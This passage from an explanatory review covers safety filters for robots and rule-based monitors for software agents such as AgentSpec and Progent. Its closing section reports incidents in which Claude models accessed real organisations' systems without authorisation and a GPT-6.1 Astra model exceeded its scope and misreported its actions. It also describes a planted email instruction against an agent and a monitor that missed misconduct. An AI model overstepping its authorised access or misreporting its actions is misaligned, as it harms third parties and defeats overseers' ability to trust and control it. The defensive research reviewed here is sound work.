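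The projector is necessary because raw latents may be similar for the wrong reasons. Two photos of the same table look much alike even if the sweets are in different places. The owner's photo also shows the brush, the tablecloth and the light from the window, and the projector has to learn that only the sweets matter. Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of images with similarity scores computed from the positions of the objects, so these scores, more than the photo, determine what the prohibition means.

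During training, the method picks random images from the world model's recordings and treats each one as something to avoid. The safety value and the fallback policy take that image's latent as an extra input, so the same two networks can later work with many different photos.

Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal calibration to pairs of images that a person would consider equally bad. They prove that lowering the margin by a constant lowers the exact safety value by the same constant, so an owner who wants more distance can change the threshold without retraining the filter.

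AnySafe tested this with a simulated car. When calibrated on pairs that counted as similar within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m, the same filter kept average minimum distances of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m from the forbidden point. Across 50 photos, it classified states with 94% accuracy, weighting safe and unsafe states equally. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle reached 97% on that obstacle. Without the projector, AnySafe's accuracy fell to 76%.

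In another test, the fallback policy kept the car safe for 50% of safe starting states when the safety value received only projected latents, compared with 92% when it received the full ones. The projector had learned to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading, which the filter needs to predict where the car will go.

Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters on a real robot arm sweeping chocolates. Each fixed filter was trained for one part of the table. Given a photo of a place between two of these parts, AnySafe detected the danger, which all three fixed filters missed.

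The method is limited to images like those in the world model's training data, so a photo of a broken glass bowl would be of little use if the recordings contained only chocolates. A single photo can also show sweets in the wrong place, but it can't express a limit such as "at most twice" or a required order such as "only after washing your wheels".

### One filter for many sentences

Many robot policies already accept instructions in ordinary language. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements. Adding a prohibition to the instruction may have no effect. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give two examples with the model π0.5. In one, the instruction included "do not hit or grasp any object", but the arm still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box. They suspect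 that the model's training data contained no such prohibitions.

Tabbara and colleagues propose a separate filter that takes the prohibition as an input. They mention two other filters from 2025 that do this for mobile robots. One uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to update the set of failure states, and then recomputes the safe states. The other translates the instruction into a structured rule and finds the objects it refers to in a 3D map. Tabbara and colleagues skip these intermediate steps and train a safety value that depends directly on the sentence stating the prohibition.

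The filter uses the part of π0.5 that processes its inputs, a network that turns images from two cameras, the sentence and the position of the arm into 968 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. The filter averages these into a single vector z. A second network learns the safety value Q(z, a) of each action a by trial and error in a simulator, using the same discounted equation as the filters for one fixed rule. Training one filter takes three to five days on a powerful graphics processor.

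The simulator supplies the margin, h. For rules of the form "avoid the wine bottle", h is the distance between the arm, including anything it holds, and the nearest forbidden object, minus 2 cm. Suppose the arm is 1 cm from the bottle and 30 cm from a milk box. Then h is −1 cm under the rule "avoid the wine bottle" and 28 cm under "avoid the milk box". The scene is the same in both cases, so the network has to use the sentence to predict the right value.

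When the value of a proposed action is too low, the filter tries up to 200 alternatives and picks the closest acceptable one. This takes about 220 milliseconds, but the arm needs a command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator waits for the filter, but a real arm couldn't. Using the fallback policy's action directly takes only 43 milliseconds, with mostly similar collision rates.

### Three tasks

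Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on three simulated tasks. In *Safe Grab*, the arm carries a block to a goal, and in *Safe Wipe* it wipes dirt off a table. Both tasks include a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book, and a sentence forbids touching one or two of them. In *Stack Blocks*, the arm must stack three or four coloured blocks in a given order, and a sentence such as "grasp the red cube" specifies the next block. The arm's own controller doesn't account for these rules. In the stacking task, it always reaches for the nearest block, which at the start is the wrong one.

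The researchers compared the general filter with a set of separate filters, one for each object or block. They also trained versions of both that received the true positions instead of images. This version of the general filter also received a code for the rule instead of the sentence. Each figure in the table comes from 50 scenes.

| Result | No filter | True positions: separate | True positions: general | Images: separate | Images: general |
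|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab: collisions | 76% | 48% | 46% | 56% | 46% |
| Grab: block delivered | 100% | 62% | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Wipe: collisions | 84% | 18% | 48% | 58% | 72% |
| Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 15% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 blocks: right order | 0% | 80% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| 3 blocks: stack finished | 0% | 28% | 48% | 34% | 52% |
| 4 blocks: right order | 0% | 92% | 94% | 50% | 64% |
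| 4 blocks: stack finished | 0% | 18% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The general filter, when given images and a sentence, reduced collisions in every avoidance test, but never to a level an owner would accept. In Safe Grab, the arm still hit a forbidden object in 23 of 50 scenes. In Safe Wipe, it hit a forbidden object in 36 of 50 scenes and removed about a tenth as much dirt as it did without a filter.

The general filter did best at stacking. Tabbara and colleagues think this is because the rules differ only in which block they name, so what the network learns about one block helps with the others. But "grasp the red cube" is an instruction rather than a prohibition. The failure set contains every state in which the gripper is not above the right block, so the arm usually starts a stage inside it, and the filter mainly guides the arm to a target.

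A filter that avoided every object would also reduce collisions, even if it ignored the sentence. To check for this, the researchers put two objects in the scene, named one in the sentence, and had the controller drive the arm towards either. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the other object in 74%. In Safe Wipe, the figures were 38% and 56%. The filter therefore responded to the sentence, though less clearly in the wiping task.

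### Objects and colours missing from training

The researchers then repeated this test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which appeared in the filter's training data. For stacking, they used yellow and purple blocks.

| Result with images | Familiar objects | New objects or colours |
|---|---|---|
| Grab: touched the named object | 26% | 52% |
| Grab: touched the other object | 74% | 60% |
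| Wipe: touched the named object | 38% | 56% |
| Wipe: touched the other object | 56% | 70% |
| 3 blocks: right order | 80% | 82% |
| 4 blocks: right order | 64% | 44% |

Tabbara and colleagues describe this as partial transfer. In Safe Grab, the filter lost most of its ability to follow the sentence when the objects were new. The arm touched the permitted object more often than the forbidden one by 48 percentage points with familiar objects, but by only 8 with new ones. In Safe Wipe, the difference shrank from 18 points to 14, but the arm touched both objects more often with new objects, so the filter was probably intervening less.

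Stacking transferred better. With four blocks, one fixed as the base, an arm picking blocks at random would get the order right about one time in six, so 44% is well above chance. With three blocks, chance is about one in two.

Tabbara and colleagues ran further tests with three blocks to find out how the filter identified its target. When they replaced the two loose cubes with cylinders in new colours and changed the sentence to match, the arm followed the right order in 72% of scenes. When the sentence still said "cube" although both objects were cylinders, the figure was 64%, so the colour word alone helped somewhat. When the objects were a cube and a cylinder of the same colour, so that only shape distinguished them, the figure was 62%. They conclude that the filter uses both colour and shape, but the evidence for shape is weak, because 62% could plausibly be due to chance if they again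 used 50 scenes.

The sentence about a cube that wasn't there is also ambiguous. The owner may have used the wrong word for the cylinder, in which case the robot should go ahead, or may have meant a cube that someone has taken away, in which case it should stop. The filter's training gives it no way to determine which the owner meant.

All of these tests used fixed sentence patterns. HazardWorld tested new wording for familiar rules and this study tested new objects in familiar wording, so neither shows whether a filter would handle a new object described in new wording, such as "careful with Grandma's coffee thing". The moka pot was new to the filter, but the training data for the pretrained network that supplied the filter's latents probably included such pots.

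### Can a vision-language model recognise a failure?

The margin in these experiments came from exact distances in a simulator, which a designer doesn't have for a real kitchen. A vision-language model could supply labels instead, by classifying whether an image shows the robot breaking a given rule. If this worked, nobody would have to label recordings by hand, as the researchers did for the bag of sweets.

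Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models. They first recorded 5,000 simulated episodes in which π0.5 moved objects around a crowded table, and the robot broke a safety rule in 88.6% of them. They then took 250 images with a failure and 250 without one from these episodes. Each model was given two camera views of the scene and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". The table shows how often six of the models answered correctly.

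| Model | All images | Failures | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 76% | 56% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 53% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 55% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64% | 33% | 95% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 61% | 86% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The best model overall missed 44% of the failures. Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos v3 Super classified every image as safe, which gave them 50% accuracy because half of the images were safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most failures, but it also misclassified 64% of the safe images as failures.

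The best model, Gemini, rarely raises false alarms, but they would still outnumber its correct alarms if failures were rare. Suppose one image in a hundred shows a failure. In 10,000 images, Gemini would find about 56 of the 100 failures and raise about 475 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

More images did not help. When the models judged sequences of ten images, the best one recognised only 38% of the sequences that contained a failure. The models also struggled to pick the safer of two images. GPT-5.5 did best and chose correctly 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

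Some of the errors began with misidentified objects. A model that doesn't recognise what the arm is holding is unlikely to detect whether the arm has pushed that object into the bottle. Gemini correctly identified the object in the gripper in 74% of images, and GPT-5.5 did so in 46%. They correctly identified the object closest to the gripper in 73% and 52%, respectively.

The test itself may account for other errors. The simulator labeled an image a failure if the robot was touching a forbidden object, directly or through another object, or if the object had toppled. But a single image doesn't always show whether an arm is touching a bottle or passing in front of it. The models were also instructed to count it as a failure if the robot had pushed a bottle aside, even if the bottle was still upright and the arm had moved away. The simulator didn't label these cases as failures, so a model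 could follow its instructions and still be marked wrong.

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet reliable enough to define failure for a filter, though they may help label training data. A filter could then learn from an owner's sentence without a simulator, but it would also learn the labelling model's mistakes. If the model regularly misses light contact, the filter will learn that light contact is allowed.

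### Tracing a collision to its cause

A collision alone doesn't show which of the three errors caused it. Replacing one input at a time with the correct answer can narrow down the cause, and the versions of the general filter with true positions do part of this. They received the rule as a code and the exact position of each object, which ruled out errors in reading a sentence or finding objects. The arm still hit forbidden objects in 46% of scenes in Safe Grab and 48% in Safe Wipe. Most of these collisions must therefore have come from misjudged actions, including cases where the filter found no safe action. For example, when two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

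With images and sentences, the collision rate stayed the same in Safe Grab but rose to 72% in Safe Wipe. The increase could come from misunderstood sentences, misjudged positions or less training, since the filters with true positions trained for ten times as many rounds. The paper doesn't include a version with true positions and a written sentence, which would show how much the language contributes.

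In videos of the failures, the arm and a bottle often overlapped in the outside camera's view, and without depth information the filter couldn't distinguish overlap from contact. Tabbara and colleagues call this the main reason the filter sometimes performs poorly. Averaging the 968 vectors may also blur the positions of objects. With a learned weighting instead, the arm touched the permitted object in Safe Grab 84% of the time, up from 74%, with no more collisions. In Safe Wipe, however, both permitted contacts and collisions increased. The weighting also increased the memory needed for training from about 0.8 to 740 gigabytes.

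A depth camera could help the robot see whether the mug is above the laptop, but it wouldn't help a robot that doesn't count soup as a drink. To catch that error before anything spills, the owner needs to see how the robot has interpreted the rule. Brunke and colleagues' system produces a readable list of object pairs and relations, and HazardWorld's interpreter draws a map. If the list for a bowl of soup doesn't include "above the laptop", the owner can add it. Tabbara and colleagues' trained filter outputs only a number for each action, so the owner would have to discover the error by testing the robot with a bowl of soup.

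## How are forbidden states described for agents that act through software?

An agent that acts through software can destroy something without any visible sign. It is usually a language model connected to *tools*, programs that search a mailbox, delete a file, send a payment or run code. The model receives text and writes a *tool call* containing the tool's name and its arguments, such as a folder or a recipient. The tool then returns its output to the model as text.

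Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during misconfigured tests. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI shelved the model, which had gone beyond the authorised scope of its tasks in internal tests.

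### What the state contains

A household robot's state is mostly positions and speeds, whereas a software agent's state includes which files exist, where their copies are, which accounts the agent can use and what permissions each one has. It also includes the messages the agent has sent, the pages it has open, and whether it is working on a real system or a test copy.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, give a formal definition in which the state is text, made up of the conversation so far, the prompts and any retrieved documents. Prohibitions enter through a mapping

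$$M : \mathcal{X} \to C$$

from the set 𝒳 of rules in ordinary language to cost functions. A rule such as "Do not reveal private data" becomes the cost C(s, a) in a constrained Markov decision process.

Text of this kind is strictly an observation, so the cost can't depend on whether a file has a backup if the text omits that information.

### Two folders of temporary files

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete temporary files. The agent finds two folders named "tmp", one under "reports" and one under "photos", with 40 files each. The user still needs some files in each folder, because a report program and a photo program keep unfinished edits there. A nightly backup covers the reports but not the photos.

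The forbidden states are those in which a file the user needs no longer exists anywhere. If nᵢ is the number of copies of needed file i, the margin is

$$h(s) = \min_i n_i - 0.5$$

We can compute it for each folder separately:

| Folder | Copies before | h before | Copies after deletion | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports/tmp | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| photos/tmp | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent sees two lists of file names, sizes and dates. The lists would be the same if the backup had covered the photos instead of the reports. A filter that receives only these lists can therefore allow both deletions and risk losing files, or refuse both and leave the job undone. The same problem arises whenever two states share one representation.

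A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days would make either deletion reversible during that time. The file lists would look the same with or without the bin, but the dynamics would differ because some action could still restore the files. Without the bin, the loss is final at once, even if the user doesn't look for the photos until next month. Once someone has read an email, no action can undo that.

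Suppose that both folders have backups but the second belongs to a colleague. The deletion can be undone, but the user had no right to request it. Whether an action is authorised depends on who owns what, who gave permission to whom, and for what purpose. The computer's permissions record only part of this, since an account may be able to delete a folder that its user should leave alone.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son, who often receives money. If a new employee is also called Bob, the agent could send the money to the wrong person, and a screenshot of the payment form might look normal.

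### Rules over tool calls

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules that a program checks while the agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

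The conditions are short programs that can use the user's request and the agent's history. For the two folders, a designer could write a rule that runs when the agent tries to delete a folder, checks whether that folder has a backup, and consults the user if there is none. The rule is easy to write, but its condition needs access to the backup service's records. The condition plays the same role as a shield's labelling function, and the rule fails if the condition returns the wrong result.

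Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on an agent that received 750 risky programming instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Without those 58 programs, the share flagged rises to 91%. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers let about one in six run because it was harmless.

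The category closest to our example was "delete sensitive files". The agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions in this category, so the experiment did not test a rule against deletion.

In a second experiment, an agent controlling a robot arm received instructions to do hazardous household tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results don't show how well the rules would cover an unlisted risk.

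OpenAI's o1, a language model from before 2025, wrote rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in scenarios not used as examples. For the household tasks, 96% of the interventions were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

### Permissions that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a set of rules for each request, since a user can't write new ones every time. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

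In an example used to explain Progent, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes letting the agent read emails and post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

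A planted instruction could also mislead the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules P′ with the old set P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the change is a *narrowing* when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

and an *expansion* otherwise. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison. Suppose the old rule allows deletion only in "reports/tmp" and the new one allows it in any folder called "tmp". The solver finds that the new rule also allows deletion in "photos/tmp", so the change is an expansion.

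Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted instructions, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the approval step can't account for the improvement. Most of the improvement came from the first set of rules, which alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of the later changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so asking a person to approve them would be practical.

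*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that instructions planted in tool results may loosen the rules during an update. Human approval prevents this loosening if the person refuses bad requests. It doesn't ensure that the rules are correct and complete, because the solver compares two sets of rules with each other, not with what the user wants.

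The request to delete temporary files shows this gap, because it authorises deletion and the first set of rules might well allow that in both folders. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and the same must be true of the agent's mistakes. A Progent rule also can't require that a file has a backup, because its conditions concern only the arguments of the call. The agent could first call a tool that lists the backups, and the language model could then restrict deletion to "reports/tmp". This change would take effect at once because it narrows the permissions, but it depends on the agent checking the backups first.

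### Learned probabilities and risk labels

A monitor can also learn from earlier runs how often a situation leads to harm. *ProbGuard* (2025) represents the agent's situation as an abstract state, defined by a few symbolic properties, and models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The monitor intervenes when the predicted risk of a violation is too high.

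Suppose we have recordings of 100 runs in which an agent opened a folder of temporary files. In 60 runs it checked for a backup first, and in 3 of those it misread the result and destroyed a needed file. In the other 40 it deleted the files straight away and destroyed a needed one 10 times. The risk on opening the folder is

$$0.6 \times \frac{3}{60} + 0.4 \times \frac{10}{40} = 0.13$$

After a check, the risk falls to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor would interrupt the agent when it opened the folder and could require a check before any deletion. A shield would compute a minimum risk of zero at that point, because the agent could leave the files alone. The chain instead reflects what the agent usually does, so a new version of the language model that behaves differently would need new recordings.

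The result depends on which properties the designer includes in the abstract state. If the state doesn't record whether the agent has checked for a backup, the estimate remains 0.13 after the check, and the monitor has no basis for letting a careful agent continue. *ProbGuard* reports better safety with no loss of task performance for robots and self-driving cars, but those results don't establish how well the method would work for files and accounts.

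*WebGuard* (2025) uses learned predictions of how individual actions on web pages affect the user. Its dataset labels each action SAFE, LOW or HIGH according to that effect. Language models often rated consequential actions as SAFE or LOW.

The paper calls for a *recall* close to 100%, meaning that the predictor should recognise almost every risky action. Misses add up over a long task. If its mistakes are independent, a predictor that recognises 95% of HIGH actions has a 64% chance of missing at least one in a task that contains 20.

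The paper also requires the predictions to hold on unseen websites. A familiar "Delete" button in a new place is similar to a new layout, but a "Rotate keys" button may be a new category for the predictor. On some sites, clicking it replaces a password that other programs use, which stops those programs from working. A model trained on text about such buttons may predict this failure, but the page may not show which programs depend on the old password.

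| Method | How it describes the situation | What could separate the two folders |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions computed from the request and the agent's history | A condition that looks up the backup |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | A rule that names the folder with a backup |
| *ProbGuard* | Symbolic properties and learned probabilities | A property that records the backup |
| *WebGuard* | A risk label for each action on a page | A page that shows whether a backup exists |

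A risk predictor that labels both deletions HIGH can still be useful if the agent then asks the user before deleting. The user gets one unnecessary question about the reports but keeps the photos.

### Not knowing a limit and disregarding it

In Anthropic's tests, each model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

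In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had described the real systems as part of a simulation. In a later assessment, which adds a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this view and found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

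To find out what influenced the models, the researchers returned to points in the recordings, changed the information they were given and let them continue. If a clearer limit changes what a model does, missing information was probably part of the problem, but it is a poor explanation if the model acknowledges the new information and acts as before. The table shows how often two of the models continued towards the real target.

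| Model | Information added | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was a real business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evidence that the system was real | About 45% |
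| Claude Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% |

More evidence that the target was a real company made no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already recognised this. It assumed that it had permission because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one and was reachable from the test network. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. It could therefore have worked out from the information it had that it lacked permission, but the question came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. With the notice in place, most of the remaining activity was reading data without changing anything.

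Mythos 5 comes closer to disregarding a limit. The added evidence raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued just as often. It also had evidence of this in the original incident. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output by itself, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1%. The explicit statement still stopped it from using the real system, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated one instead.

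A reminder of the permitted systems also had less effect on Mythos 5's next action when it came earlier in the text. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its text, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, even though the reminder was still in the model's observation.

A third model, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped, but in reruns from that point, each up to ten actions long, it did so only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of finding that its assigned target was gone. Some of its behaviour may therefore have come from having no acceptable way to stop.

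These experiments involve few incidents, and language models classified many of the outputs. In simulated versions of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show whether they would respect the limits of a real system.

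The agent's own description of the state can also mislead a safety mechanism. Anthropic found that a monitor relying on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was involved. Rai reports that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. If an agent says it deleted only the reports folder, a monitor that relies on that statement will miss the deletion of the photos.

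Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission. It also describes a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. Neither article establishes whether the model misunderstood its limits or ignored them, and finding out would require an experiment like Anthropic's.

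In its July account, Anthropic thought that the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. Because the effect of the reminder fades, there is reason to list those systems in a rule as well, which a program can apply to every tool call however long the task has been running. The list would have to give the exact addresses of the test machines, because a rule that allowed access to any system with the fictional company's name could have let Opus 4.7 attack the real company with that name.
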